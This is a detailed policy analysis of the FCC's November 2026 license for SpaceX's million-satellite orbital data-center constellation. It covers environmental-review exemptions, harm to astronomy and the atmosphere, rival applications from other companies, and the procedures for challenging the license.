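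The FCC had proposed the change in 2025, based on Congress's 2023 amendment to NEPA. The amendment excludes agency decisions "with effects located entirely outside of the jurisdiction of the United States". SpaceX argued that satellites plainly qualify, and cited the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, under which no country can claim any part of space.

The treaty settles where the satellites are, but the amendment's test is whether their effects fall "entirely" outside the United States, which is hard to argue. Satellites over Arizona reflect sunlight onto telescopes in Arizona. Metal from a re-entry spreads through the upper atmosphere and eventually settles around the world, including on the United States.

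PEER made this point in the title of its press release, *FCC Must Consider Impacts of Million-Satellite Constellation* (2026), and in the subheading it accused SpaceX of opposing any review of effects "in the United States". Whitehouse, Fitzgerland and Bear (2026) wrote the group's formal comment, *NEPA and SpaceX Orbital Data Centers*. One of these lawyers is a former general counsel of the White House council that oversees NEPA.

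The objectors seem to have the better reading of the amendment, but they might still not have obtained an environmental study. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on the scope of an environmental review. Judges owe agencies less deference on whether NEPA applies at all, because that depends on what the statute means.

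### Which of these does the November order rely on?

According to press accounts of the order, the FCC set aside the objections because it lacked authority over them. None of the accounts connects the ruling to the September exemption, although the bureau had little reason to write a long environmental analysis after that vote.

The FCC seems not to have fully abandoned its older approach. Semblen relays a Reuters report in which the FCC calls concerns about re-entry "speculative and not supported in the record". An agency would use that reasoning to reject evidence under a categorical exclusion, but an agency with no authority over a subject does not need to assess the evidence. Semblen does not name the document it is quoting. If it is the November order, the bureau gave itself a second ground in case a court rejects the first.

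The two court cases are weak support for a ruling on authority, because neither held that the FCC lacks the power to consider such objections. The court decided *Viasat* on the question of who may sue. In *Dark-Sky*, it upheld a decision in which the FCC had considered the objections and found them insufficient.

### Can the FCC consider astronomy in the public interest?

The FCC had already ruled on 9 July 2026 that light pollution and interference with telescopes fell outside its authority, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space* (2026). It made that ruling when it approved Eärendil-1, a test satellite proposed by Reflect Orbital, a California start-up. The satellite would use an 18-meter-square reflector to shine sunlight onto chosen places at night.

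In a response quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the American Astronomical Society warned that, under the same logic, the FCC could not consider even the 50,000 reflectors the company eventually wants. Less than five months later, the bureau applied that logic to a million satellites.

The FCC has a respectable legal case. In *NAACP v. Federal Power Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court held that "the public interest" in a statute takes its meaning from the statute's purposes and does not permit an agency to pursue every public good. An energy regulator therefore could not use the phrase to police employment discrimination. The Communications Act is about communications, and a satellite's brightness does not interfere with radio. SpaceX made a similar argument in March, when it wrote that the FCC had no brightness rules and no jurisdiction to adopt any.

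The difficulty is that the FCC has not been this strict about its purposes elsewhere:

- It made orbital debris rules under its general licensing powers, although no statute tells it to regulate debris. The usual defense is that debris can destroy communications satellites.
- It earlier required SpaceX to have a coordination agreement with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that funds most US ground-based astronomy, as the astronomical society has pointed out.
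- It counted investment and leadership in AI among the benefits of Starmind, and neither is a communications benefit.

The last of these is the most awkward, because the FCC counts a data center's economic benefits as part of the public interest but excludes the harm the same data center does to an observatory that the government paid for. Congress has told the FCC to encourage new technologies, which partly explains why it counts the benefits. The American Astronomical Society built its petition around the harm to observatories, which it described as wasted taxpayer dollars.

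The society's better-known argument is that no other licensing agency can take astronomy into account. *U.S. approval of giant 'space mirror' satellite alarms astronomers* (Randolph, 2026) likewise concluded that the July ruling left no one responsible for regulating light pollution from satellites. The argument is stronger as policy than as law. An agency does not gain a power because nobody else has it, so the natural remedy is a new law.

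The FCC's position is weaker on re-entry than on astronomy. Its five-year rule requires SpaceX to send retired satellites into the atmosphere, so the agency can hardly treat the emissions from their burning as outside its responsibility.

### What would a million satellites do to telescopes?

A satellite shines by reflecting sunlight and disappears when it enters the Earth's shadow. The shadow reaches higher orbits later in the evening. At the equator, satellites passing overhead at 560 km are still lit for about 20 minutes after the sky becomes fully dark, and those at 985 km for about 50 minutes. The same happens in reverse before dawn. This is the basis of the society's complaint, which Semblen quotes, that the satellites would be "extremely bright objects for longer periods in the night sky".

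Although the dawn-dusk satellites would be in near-constant sunlight, they would not be visible all night. For an observer near the equator, even the highest would set about two hours after the Sun. The satellites would interfere mainly with observations in the early evening and the hours before dawn, when astronomers look for asteroids that orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does.

The other half of the system would cause trouble because of the tilt of its orbits, which SpaceX set at about 30 degrees. A satellite in a tilted orbit spends more of its time near its highest latitudes than anywhere else, so these satellites would spend the most time near 30 degrees north and south. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, a US-funded telescope built to photograph the whole southern sky every few nights, stands at 30 degrees south.

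By a rough calculation, if a million satellites were spread evenly around the Earth at 700 km, 15 to 20 would cross Rubin's field of view during a 30-second exposure pointed straight up. Each sunlit satellite would leave a streak. The bunching near 30 degrees would raise the number for the tilted shells, and the Earth's shadow would cut the number of streaks to few or none for much of the night.

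Satellites would also leave trails in images taken by telescopes in orbit. *Satellite megaconstellations will threaten space-based astronomy* (Borlaff, Marcum and Howell, 2025) simulated what four space telescopes would see if companies launched the roughly 560,000 satellites they had proposed by then. At least one trail would appear in about 40 percent of the Hubble Space Telescope's images and about 96 percent of those from the other three, which have wider fields of view. China's planned Xuntian telescope would average 92 trails per exposure. Starmind alone would have nearly twice as many satellites as the simulation included.

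Satellite trails ruin only part of an image. Software can mask them, and repeated exposures can fill the gaps, though this takes more telescope time. The worst losses are in observations that nobody can repeat, such as a brief flash from a distant explosion. The American Astronomical Society (2026) made the same general argument about lost data against Starcloud, a start-up that has applied for 88,000 data-center satellites, so its objection is not specific to SpaceX.

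### The magnitude 7 target

In response, SpaceX aims to make each satellite as faint as magnitude 7. Higher magnitudes are fainter, and the naked eye can see to about magnitude 6 under a dark sky. The NSF, Rubin and the International Astronomical Union all recommend this threshold of 7. SpaceX says it is testing ways to shade the satellite body, radiator and solar arrays or turn them away from observers, as well as computer models that predict how bright a design will look from the ground.

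Magnitude 7 is a serious engineering target but a hard one for a satellite as big as AI1, even though Starlink has given SpaceX more experience with reducing satellite brightness than any other company has. BlueWalker 3, a test satellite with a flat antenna of 64 square meters, reached magnitude 0.4, which is more than 400 times as bright as magnitude 7. AI1 has more than 12 times that area. Its arrays will face the Sun rather than the ground, which helps a great deal, but turning them further to reduce interference with telescopes would reduce the power they generate.

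SpaceX also states its target in terms of "operational brightness". Satellites still climbing to their operating orbits are lower and often brighter, and more than 10,000 could be climbing at a time.

More seriously, the target limits how bright each streak is but not how many there are. Rubin's camera can correct much of the damage from a trail fainter than about magnitude 7, but the trail remains, and astronomers set that threshold with far fewer satellites in mind. Meeting the target would probably preserve the naked-eye view of the sky, but for large survey telescopes it would only make the problem easier to manage.

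### Radio noise and heat

The FCC clearly can regulate the radio astronomy part of this dispute, because radio telescopes use the spectrum it manages. The astronomical society worried that harmonics, weak signals a transmitter produces at multiples of its intended frequency, would add up across a million satellites. SpaceX replied that only satellites with failed lasers would transmit, that it would filter the harmonics, and that radio astronomy has no allocation next to the frequencies SpaceX requested. This reply answers the concern about transmitters well.

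It does not deal with leakage from other electronics. *The growing impact of unintended Starlink broadband emission on radio astronomy in the SKA-Low frequency range* (Grigg, Tingay and Sokolowski, 2025) reports a search of about 76 million images from a prototype station in Western Australia, on the site of what will be the world's largest low-frequency radio telescope. The search detected 1,806 different Starlink satellites at frequencies where Starlink does not intentionally transmit. In some data sets, up to 30 percent of the images contained a Starlink satellite.

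A satellite leaks this way whether or not its radio is on. AI1 would carry a rack of processors and well over 100 kilowatts of power equipment, which could leak even if SpaceX keeps its promise of radio silence. Shielding may solve the problem, but international radio rules, which set limits for transmitters, have no explicit limit for this kind of leakage.

A less familiar concern is that Starmind's satellites would be warm, and infrared telescopes detect warmth. If AI1 sheds 150 kilowatts from both faces of 100 square meters of body and radiator, those surfaces would run at about 75°C and glow most strongly at a wavelength of around 8 micrometers, at the edge of one of the few infrared bands that ground-based telescopes can observe through the atmosphere. The solar arrays would give off several times as much heat as the radiator, because their 700 square meters of panel would absorb a great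 deal of sunlight and turn only part of it into electricity.

SpaceX acknowledges that no widely accepted standards exist for infrared emissions. It says it is working with the NSF to measure their likely effect and write guidelines like those for visible light. Nobody has much evidence yet on how serious the effect would be.

Space Daily's *SpaceX has asked to operate up to one million AI satellites* (2026) concludes that the satellites' heat would barely affect global temperature. The arithmetic supports this, since 120 gigawatts of computing is about a millionth of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs.

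### Metals from re-entries

When a satellite burns up, much of its aluminum turns into fine particles of aluminum oxide, which can take years to settle out of the upper atmosphere. The particles can absorb and scatter sunlight and provide surfaces for chemical reactions that destroy ozone.

*Investigating the Potential Atmospheric Accumulation and Radiative Impact of the Coming Increase in Satellite Reentry Frequency* (Maloney et al., 2025) models the effects of adding 10,000 tons of alumina to the atmosphere each year, the amount it estimates for around 2040, with some 60,000 satellites in low orbit. In the simulation, temperatures in parts of the upper atmosphere near the poles changed by as much as 1.5°C, and winds in the southern polar vortex slowed by about 10 percent. Those winds help determine the size of the Antarctic ozone hole.

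A full Starmind fleet would go far beyond that scenario. If a million three-ton satellites each lasted five years, 600,000 tons of hardware would re-enter every year. Even if only 1 percent of it became aluminum vapor, the resulting alumina would exceed the amount in the study. Meteors, by comparison, bring in roughly 10,000 to 20,000 tons of material a year, most of it rock. Simply multiplying the modeled effects by 50 would be unreliable, because the atmosphere may not respond in proportion and SpaceX has not published what AI1 is made of.

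There are few direct measurements of re-entry pollution. In February 2025, scientists in northern Germany used a laser instrument to detect a plume of lithium at an altitude of about 96 km, where the concentration was roughly ten times normal. They traced it to the upper stage of a SpaceX Falcon 9 rocket that had re-entered about 20 hours earlier. Wing and colleagues reported the result in 2026.

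This evidence bears on the FCC's reasoning in January 2026, when it dismissed concerns about alumina from Starlink because objectors had added nothing new to the record in three years. Objectors may have filed nothing new, but scientists had published new findings in that time. The European studies on which the FCC had relied also predated any proposal for a system of this size.

### Soot from launches

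Three days before the grant, SatNews' *Scientists and Regulators Weigh 150x Emission Claims* (2026) highlighted an estimate of Starmind's effect on emissions. According to the Reuters report that Semblen relays, researchers at University College London estimate that Starmind could raise emissions from launches and re-entries roughly 70 to 150 times. The estimate assumes that SpaceX builds the whole system; a pilot fleet of a few thousand satellites would have a small fraction of the effect.

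Rockets warm the atmosphere more than their fuel consumption suggests because they release soot at high altitudes, where rain cannot wash it out. Earlier work involving the same university found that rocket soot causes about 500 times as much warming as the same mass of soot from sources near the ground.

The effect on ozone is less certain. Revell and colleagues, in *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (2025), modeled 2,040 launches a year by 2030 and found that the world would lose about 0.3 percent of its ozone, and Antarctica nearly 4 percent in spring. SpaceX would need a similar number of Starship flights a year to finish Starmind by 2040. But part of the loss in the study came from chlorine in solid-fuel rockets. Starship burns methane, which contains no chlorine, but it is far larger than the rockets in today's launch statistics. Revell, quoted by Semblen, called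 the plan arguably the "largest experiment in atmospheric chemistry".

SpaceX cited a statement in a 2022 government report that rocket launches "presently" reduce ozone by much less than 0.1 percent. The world was then launching fewer than 200 rockets a year, so the figure is weak evidence about the effect of launching thousands a year.

SpaceX also argued that the FAA already reviews launches. That is true enough for the early fleet, but the full system would need more than ten times as many Starship flights a year as existing reviews allow. The FAA would have to approve the increase, probably site by site, and no agency is responsible for assessing the combined effect of the whole program. In 2026 the FAA also proposed waiving some environmental rules at launch sites, and the Center for Space Environmentalism has filed comments on the proposal.

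### Is orbit cleaner than the ground?

SpaceX told the FCC that orbital data centers are the most environmentally responsible way to meet demand for AI, because they spare land, water and the power grid. It referred to "extensive study" but gave no figures comparing orbital data centers with those on the ground.

The claim is plausible for carbon dioxide. A Starship launch burns enough methane to produce about 3,000 tons of carbon dioxide, or 60 to 100 tons per satellite if it carries 30 to 50. Over five years, AI1 would supply computers with about 5.3 million kilowatt-hours. A gas-fired power station would emit around 2,100 tons of carbon dioxide to generate that much. Launch emissions are therefore only 3 to 5 percent of what the satellite might save, before counting emissions from making the satellite and its fuel. The advantage shrinks if the alternative on the ground is solar or nuclear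 power.

This comparison leaves out soot and alumina, the particles that worry atmospheric scientists. Data centers on the ground do not put metal into the stratosphere. Whether orbit is cleaner overall depends on how much harm these particles do, and scientists cannot yet determine that for a fleet of this size. An environmental study would normally make this kind of overall comparison.

### What SpaceX has to do for astronomers and the atmosphere

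The November order appears to contain no limit on brightness. Press accounts of its conditions mention none, and a limit would be hard to reconcile with the FCC's ruling that brightness is outside its jurisdiction. The press accounts also describe no special condition for radio astronomy, although SpaceX's duty to avoid harmful interference should protect radio telescopes on the frequencies reserved for them.

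Only voluntary commitments remain. Besides the brightness target, SpaceX says it will keep working with the NSF and the National Radio Astronomy Observatory under an existing agreement, which includes steering Starlink's beams away from sensitive telescopes. It reports no harmful incidents so far. It also plans to time some re-entries so scientists can measure them, and to expand the fleet in phases so it can adjust to the results.

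The astronomical society overreached in calling this phased approach an implicit admission that the threats are real, since SpaceX would have to build the system in phases anyway. A better criticism is that SpaceX has not named a level of soot or alumina at which it would stop.

Some of these promises might still bind SpaceX. When the FCC licensed Reflect Orbital's mirror, it required the company to keep the commitments in its application, including one to coordinate with NASA and the NSF on astronomy. A similar clause for Starmind would help a little, but SpaceX mostly offered goals and promises to collaborate, and a breach of either would be hard to prove.

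The ruling on authority also removes one of SpaceX's reasons to make such promises. In *Dark-Sky*, SpaceX's efforts to dim its satellites were part of the legal justification for skipping an environmental study. If the FCC needs no such justification, those efforts depend on SpaceX's goodwill and its wish to avoid a new law.

The same ruling could complicate SpaceX's future request to open the four upper shells. The main environmental argument for leaving retired satellites in disposal orbits is that they would not burn up in the atmosphere. The FCC will find it hard to give SpaceX credit for avoiding pollution from re-entries when it has said it has no authority over that pollution.

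## In what sense is this the first authorization of its kind?

Starmind is the first constellation of data centers that the FCC has licensed, but other satellites were already doing AI computing in orbit. Several other American companies have applied for similar licenses.

According to Canales, the FCC's news release called the grant the first authorization in US history for a constellation of data centers in space, which appears to be correct. Inquisitr also called it the agency's first approval of "a complete AI satellite constellation", but "complete" is too strong because SpaceX can use only two of its six shells so far. Szondy described it as the first US authorization to launch up to a million satellites, which is true whatever the satellites are for.

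### Computers already in orbit

Satellites have processed data on board for decades. Iridium's telephone satellites, first launched in 1997, route calls among themselves. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, launched in 2020, used an AI chip to discard cloudy pictures before sending the rest to the ground. Computing on satellites like these supports another job, such as carrying calls or taking pictures, while the operator of an orbital data center sells the computing itself, often on data from elsewhere.

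Starcloud-1 was much closer to that. Starcloud, a start-up in Redmond, Washington, launched the 60 kg satellite on 2 November 2025 with the first Nvidia H100 in space, according to Introl's *The Orbital Data Center Race* (2026). The H100 is a processor designed for data centers on the ground. Starcloud used it to train a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare and to search images from another company's satellites for lifeboats and wildfires. By any reasonable definition, Starcloud-1 was an orbital data center, though a tiny one. AI1 would weigh 50 times as much and carry 72 processors.

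Starcloud-1 presumably flew under an ordinary radio license. The FCC reviews a satellite's transmissions, orbit and disposal, and the type of processor on board makes little difference to these. So the agency could easily have licensed a computer in orbit without ruling on orbital data centers in general. Inquisitr reports that Google also launched a satellite before the grant, in October 2026, carrying an AI server for its Project Suncatcher.

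Starmind would not be the first group of computing satellites. In April, Kepler Communications, a Canadian company, was flying the largest compute cluster in orbit, according to Network World's *Space data-center news* (2026). In China, ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab launched the first 12 satellites of their Three-Body computing constellation in May 2025. The FCC's claim holds because it covers only US authorizations.

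### What is new about this license

The FCC had never licensed a constellation whose main purpose was computing, or one anywhere near this size. In *To ODC or not to ODC*, an analysis for the Secure World Foundation, Christensen and Shi (2026) put the number of active satellites of every kind at just over 15,000 in May. Starmind's maximum is more than 60 times that, and they call it "the first actual mega-constellation", since "mega" is the prefix for a million. SpaceX has not yet deployed a constellation of that size.

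Starmind is also new in needing radio only as a backup. The FCC has long licensed satellites that do something other than communicate, such as photographing the Earth, but those satellites need radio every day to send their pictures down. Reflect Orbital's mirror, which the FCC approved in July, is a closer comparison because reflecting sunlight uses no spectrum, though its operator still needs radio to control it.

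The main permission such a system needs is still a radio license, which is a fragile basis for regulation. If SpaceX left out the backup radio and relied on lasers alone, the FCC might have nothing to license.

Christensen and Shi quote a filing on Starcloud's larger plans in which NASA warned that laser links between satellites could "interrupt observations" and damage sensitive detectors. NASA also feared that the lasers could blind star trackers, the cameras that satellites use to work out which way they are pointing. Starmind's lasers would run constantly, and they need no frequency license.

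No other agency has clear authority to oversee orbital data centers. The Commerce Department proposed a certification process for new kinds of space activity in March 2026, but it would be voluntary, and as of May the House had not advanced a bill to give any agency the power to regulate such activity. Leaders of both parties on the House science committee objected that the FCC's proposed licensing overhaul exceeded its authority over space safety. Orbital data centers could get less oversight if Congress limited the FCC's role without giving the job to another agency.

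### The other applications

Christensen and Shi list nine planned systems, five of them American. The other four are two Chinese systems, one Indian and one Japanese, and three of those would have fewer than 20 satellites. Orbital Compute, a start-up whose team includes veterans of SpaceX and Amazon Leo according to Broadband Breakfast's *Orbital Seeks FCC Approval for 100,000 Satellite Data Center Constellation*, applied after they published the list. That makes at least five American plans besides Starmind:

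| Company | Satellites | Orbits | Filed in 2026 | Status at the FCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starcloud | 88,000 | 600–850 km, dawn-dusk | February | Accepted 13 March, pending |
| Blue Origin (Project Sunrise) | 51,600 | 500–1,800 km, sun-synchronous | 19 March | Accepted 17 April, pending |
| Cowboy Space (Stampede) | 20,000 | 700–1,000 km, dawn-dusk | 11 May | Accepted 12 June, pending |
| Orbital Compute | 100,000 | 500–850 km, sun-synchronous | 24 June | Accepted 31 July, pending |
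| Google and Planet (Project Suncatcher) | 81 | About 650 km, dawn-dusk | – | Not among the applicants Christensen and Shi name |

Advanced Television's *Starcloud wants 88,000 satellites* (2026) gives the date the FCC accepted Starcloud's application. The file number, which appears in comments by Secure World Foundation (2026), suggests that Starcloud opened its file on 2 February, three days after SpaceX applied. The dates for Blue Origin, Cowboy Space and Orbital come from the 17 April, 12 June and 31 July issues of the FCC's public notice series *Applications Accepted for Filing* (2026). Google's figure of 81 satellites comes from a reference design in a research paper, and the company may build something different.

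The four pending applications together cover 259,600 satellites, about a quarter of Starmind's maximum. Smith confirms that the FCC had approved only SpaceX's application as of 25 November. The agency will decide the others under its regular procedures, but EconoTimes gives no dates. If each took as long after acceptance as Starmind's did, the decisions would come between early January and late May 2027.

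The rivals' requests closely resemble SpaceX's. Blue Origin, Cowboy Space and Orbital want the same two frequency ranges that SpaceX received, for the same purpose of controlling their satellites. All four applicants asked the FCC to waive its processing-round, milestone and bond rules. Starcloud's *Waiver Requests* draws on the same parts of the FCC's October 2025 proposal as SpaceX's requests did, and states that the company "explicitly disclaims any priority status". Orbital asked to stay out of a Ka-band processing round that the FCC had open when it applied. The deadline for that round was 6 July, according to Ex Terra JSC.

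The companies are less alike. SpaceX already has Starlink to carry Starmind's data. Blue Origin would rely on TeraWave, a network of 5,408 satellites that GeekWire describes as planned. Orbital would connect by laser to other companies' satellites, so it may have to buy capacity from a competitor. As of May, Starcloud had launched one demonstration satellite, and Blue Origin had never operated satellites of its own.

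Other parties have already questioned the rivals' plans. NASA objected to Blue Origin's Project Sunrise on 5 May because of its scale and lack of technical clarity, according to SatNews' *NASA Objects to Blue Origin's "Project Sunrise"* (2026). NASA uses milder language in the part of its filing that Christensen and Shi quote, calling for "transparency, technical rigor, and coordination" in proportion to the system's size. SpaceX, which had complained about its competitors' petitions, pressed the FCC to examine Blue Origin's application just as closely, according to the news aggregator Particle.news (*Blue Origin Files 'Project Sunrise' for 51,600 Orbital Data-Center Satellites*). The Center for Space Environmentalism has filed comments on all four pending applications.

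### Does going first give SpaceX priority?

SpaceX's license gives it no protection from interference, so it has no priority in using frequencies. If the FCC gives the other data-center companies the same terms, none of them will be able to demand protection from the others. That should rarely matter while the radios are off. It would matter if a severe solar storm disrupted lasers on several fleets at once, because the companies would then all need the same narrow frequencies to regain control.

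SpaceX told the FCC that it claimed no priority in orbits either, and press accounts of the November order mention none. In its notices for the rivals, the FCC gives a standard warning that a decision on one application may depend on another "earlier in the queue". The warning also covers unrelated applications in the same notices, and a queue matters most when two companies want something only one can have.

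Being authorized first still helps SpaceX in practice. All four pending applications include altitudes that Starmind is authorized to use, so the applicants may have to plan around it. Google's reference design avoids the problem because its 650 km altitude falls in the gap between Starmind's lower and upper shells.

SpaceX's advantage is weaker in the upper shells, where it still needs approval of a final debris plan. Starcloud and Cowboy Space want to operate at some of the same altitudes. If the FCC licensed either company there before SpaceX filed its plan, SpaceX would have to account for that company's satellites. Keeping those shells closed therefore gives competitors some time to catch up.

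### Which terms could the FCC use again?

The November order does not formally settle the other cases. In *Vernal Enterprises v. FCC* (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington held that staff decisions do not bind the agency unless it has endorsed them. But under the same court's ruling in *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the FCC must explain why it treats similar applicants differently, so a rival that accepts SpaceX's terms will have a good argument for getting the same license.

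The radio terms are the easiest to reuse for other applicants. The rivals want a similar backup link, and the duty to stop transmitting if the link causes harmful interference can apply to a fleet of any size. The ruling that astronomy and the environment are outside the FCC's authority is just as easy to reuse, since it doesn't depend on who is applying.

The milestones and the lack of a bond match the FCC's new rules for any system outside a processing round, so rivals can probably expect the same terms. Nine years after licensing, the milestones would require Cowboy Space to have 2,000 satellites in operation and Orbital to have 10,000, compared with 100,000 for Starmind.

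Start-ups may benefit most from the FCC's refusal to judge whether orbital data centers are commercially viable. Starcloud told the agency that its promises were "not speculative" and cited $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud companies. Letters of interest are not orders, so a skeptical regulator could have given the figure little weight, but the FCC won't need to consider it if it follows the Starmind decision.

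The 600 km limit should not become a general rule. Starcloud wants to operate at 600 km and above, and Cowboy Space at 700 km and above, so the same limit would leave them essentially no orbits to start in. The limit reflects the state of SpaceX's debris plan, and a company that submits a convincing plan for higher orbits has a fair claim to use them from the start. According to Particle.news, Blue Origin has promised to bring its satellites down within five years, so it may not need the permission for disposal orbits that the FCC deferred for SpaceX. It would still have to show that it can do so from as high as 1,800 km.

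SpaceX's experience is the hardest part of its case for others to match. The FCC has years of data from Starlink on how SpaceX avoids collisions and disposes of satellites. It has nothing comparable from the start-ups, so it could reasonably license a small first batch from each and wait for results before allowing more.

The Secure World Foundation wants a similar approach for all the applicants. Christensen and Shi recommend partial grants, no waivers and approval in phases while the FCC studies the combined effects of very large constellations. The November order is a partial grant, but the FCC waived the processing round for SpaceX.

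The case for studying combined effects gets stronger with each license. The FCC limits the risk that debris from a re-entering satellite will kill or injure someone to 1 in 10,000 per satellite. If every satellite barely met that limit, disposing of a full Starmind fleet once would be expected to cause about 100 casualties, and the four pending systems would add 26. The real figures should be far lower if the satellites burn up almost completely, as SpaceX designs its Starlinks to do. But the FCC could approve all five systems under this limit without deciding what total risk is acceptable.

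## Who can still challenge the license, and what other permissions does Starmind need?

Objectors have until Monday, 28 December 2026, to ask the FCC to change its decision, and the license stays in force while they do. Pultarova (2026) reported in *Pollution and collision risks* on 7 December that opponents in the United States and abroad were looking for ways to overturn the decision. Press coverage up to that date mentions no formal challenge by Amazon, Viasat, the American Astronomical Society or any environmental group.

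Even if nobody challenges the license, SpaceX can't put Starmind into service until it also has approval to launch the satellites and licenses for the ground stations that would control them by radio.

### Why opponents can't go straight to court

Because the November order is a staff decision, opponents can ask the Space Bureau to reconsider it or file an application for review, which asks the commissioners to overrule the bureau. Under the Communications Act, opponents must seek the commissioners' review before they can appeal a staff decision to a court.

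Both requests are due within 30 days of public notice. The FCC released the order on the day before Thanksgiving, so the thirtieth day is Christmas Day. Under FCC rules, a deadline that falls on a holiday moves to the next business day, so the requests are due by 28 December.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Petition for reconsideration | Space Bureau | 28 December 2026 |
| Application for review | The commissioners | 28 December 2026 |
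| Review on the commissioners' own initiative | The commissioners | 4 January 2027 |
| Appeal | Federal appeals court in Washington | 30 days after public notice of the commissioners' decision |

An objector has to choose between the first two. Someone with new evidence generally goes to the bureau, because the commissioners won't consider facts or arguments that the bureau had no chance to address. Someone who thinks the bureau misread the law can go directly to the commissioners. If some objectors petition the bureau for reconsideration and others go to the commissioners, the commissioners wait until the bureau has dealt with the petitions, so one petition can delay everyone else in getting to court.

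Anyone who took no part in the original case must explain why they couldn't. Amazon, Viasat and the astronomical society don't have to, because they all petitioned against the application. Neither does PEER, whose lawyers, Whitehouse and colleagues, filed comments on the day of the March deadline.

The groups that petitioned the FCC in July, through Earthjustice, for a joint environmental study also prepared for a later dispute by asking it to add their material to the record of every data center application the petition covered. They can now say that the bureau had their arguments, but SpaceX can reply that the groups raised them four months after petitions to deny were due.

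SpaceX could object too, since it did not get everything it asked for. FCC rules let an applicant reject a partial or conditional grant within 30 days. The agency then cancels the grant and holds a hearing. But SpaceX has little reason to risk a million-satellite license over milestones that begin in 2033.

### Who is likely to file?

Environmental groups seem most likely to file a challenge. In July, Earthjustice said of the FCC's legal duties, "If we have to sue so that they comply, we will." Alaska Native News' *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval of SpaceX’s 1 Million Data Center* (2026) reports that after the grant, Earthjustice lawyer Jan Hasselman accused the agency of blatantly ignoring the law and trying to hide this with a holiday release.

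The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" in a statement quoted in *FCC Approves One Million Musk Satellites* (Grossman, 2026). *Astronomers Warn SpaceX's Orbital Data Centers Could Threaten Night Sky* (Keith, 2026) reported further warnings from the society on 2 December.

We can infer little from the lack of filings so far, because lawyers often use all the time they have. The bureau approved Reflect Orbital's mirror satellite on 9 July, and groups opposing the approval applied for review about a month later. SatNews' *DarkSky International Petitions Full FCC to Overturn Approval of Reflect Orbital's Space-Mirror* (2026) reported the application on 15 August. According to PEER, the groups argued that the bureau had not properly addressed several dangers, including eye injuries from the reflected light.

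Much of that filing would not apply to Starmind, which has no mirror to aim at the ground. But the bureau made the same ruling on light pollution in both cases, so the same groups could challenge it again.

Amazon and Viasat have less to gain from challenging the license than they did in March, because the license requires SpaceX to stop any transmission that causes them harmful interference. Viasat also failed to show a sufficient injury when it brought an environmental challenge against Starlink. Amazon has another reason to hesitate because Blue Origin, which Amazon's founder owns, wants the same waivers for its own data center satellites.

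Opponents could also argue that the bureau should not have decided the case. The FCC's rules on delegation have long barred the bureau from acting on applications that raise novel arguments the commissioners have not considered. The FCC itself publicized Starmind as the first authorization of its kind in US history, which makes it harder to describe the case as routine.

SpaceX has a decent answer, because the commissioners had recently voted on two of the main legal questions, the licensing rules in July and the environmental exemption in September. Winning the argument might not help opponents much, because the commissioners could adopt the bureau's decision as their own.

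### How long could a challenge take?

A challenge to the license could take years to resolve. The FCC's *Authorization and Order* (2026) for Starlink, issued in January, notes that petitions for reconsideration of the December 2022 Gen2 license were still pending. By then, the FCC had left them undecided for about three years while SpaceX launched the satellites.

DarkSky International avoided that delay in the same case because the commissioners themselves had voted on the 2022 license, so it could appeal immediately. It had a ruling by July 2024. Opponents of Starmind must first wait for the commissioners to decide an application for review, and they have no legal deadline for doing so. If the commissioners took three years and the court then took as long as it did over Gen2, the court would rule around the middle of 2031.

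Courts can order an agency to stop delaying, but they rarely do. In *In re Core Communications* (2008), the federal appeals court in Washington ordered the FCC to justify a set of telephone payment rules, six years after finding the agency's explanation inadequate.

The commissioners may decide much faster this time. Carr has praised the grant, and a quick refusal to review it would bring SpaceX closer to a license that nobody can contest. It would also let opponents go to court sooner.

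Filing a challenge does not suspend the license. The bureau's licensing decisions take effect on public notice unless it gives another date, according to the FCC's *Actions Taken* (2026). Opponents can request a stay, an order that suspends the license during the dispute, but they would need to show that they will probably win and that they face serious harm soon. Such harm is difficult to show while SpaceX has no satellites ready to launch in large numbers. In 2021 the Washington appeals court refused to stop Starlink launches while it heard Viasat's case.

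If opponents won, the court could cancel the license or leave it in force while the FCC corrected its reasoning. SpaceX therefore risks losing the use of anything it builds in the meantime, but the risk is probably modest, because judges are reluctant to cancel a permission that people already rely on when the agency seems able to fix its decision.

Opponents could also challenge the environmental exemption that the commissioners adopted in September. Challengers can take an FCC rule straight to a federal appeals court, normally within 60 days of the rule's publication in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. If a court struck down the exemption, the FCC would find it harder to defend licensing Starmind without an environmental review.

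That case could settle whether environmental law covers U.S.-licensed satellites whose effects may reach the ground. The law firm Morgan Lewis called this a novel question in its August 2026 analysis, *Orbital Data Centers Could Put National Environmental Policy Act to the Test*.

### Permissions the license does not give

| Permission | Who decides | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
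| To launch the satellites | FAA | About 145 Starship flights a year approved or cleared; the full system needs many more |
| To register the frequencies internationally | ITU, on a filing from the FCC | No registration reported for Starmind |
| To use ground stations abroad | Each country's regulator | No approval reported for Starmind |
| To use ground stations in the United States | Space Bureau | No license reported for Starmind |

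The FAA's approval matters most because SpaceX can't do without it.

### Launches

Before licensing a flight, the FAA assesses the danger to people and property, requires the operator to cover possible damage, and consults other agencies about national security and foreign policy. It must also complete an environmental review before licensing launches from a new site or allowing more launches, though completing the review does not guarantee a license.

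The FAA also reviews a rocket's cargo, but its rules exclude the aspects of a satellite that the FCC regulates, so it won't repeat the FCC's review of collision risk or disposal. Starmind's satellites would not need FAA re-entry licenses, because that requirement applies to vehicles designed to return largely intact.

The 145 flights Canales counts are split among three sites. The FAA's environmental approvals allow up to 25 launches a year from Starbase in Texas and 44 from Launch Complex 39A at NASA's Kennedy Space Center. KeepTrack's *FAA Approves Starship Launches from LC-39A, FCC Accepts Orbital Data Center Filing* covered the Kennedy approval. The Air Force cleared up to 76 a year from a pad at Cape Canaveral in its own environmental review.

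These limits apply to all Starship flights, including those SpaceX needs for Starlink and NASA's Moon program. SpaceX can demonstrate Starmind within these limits.

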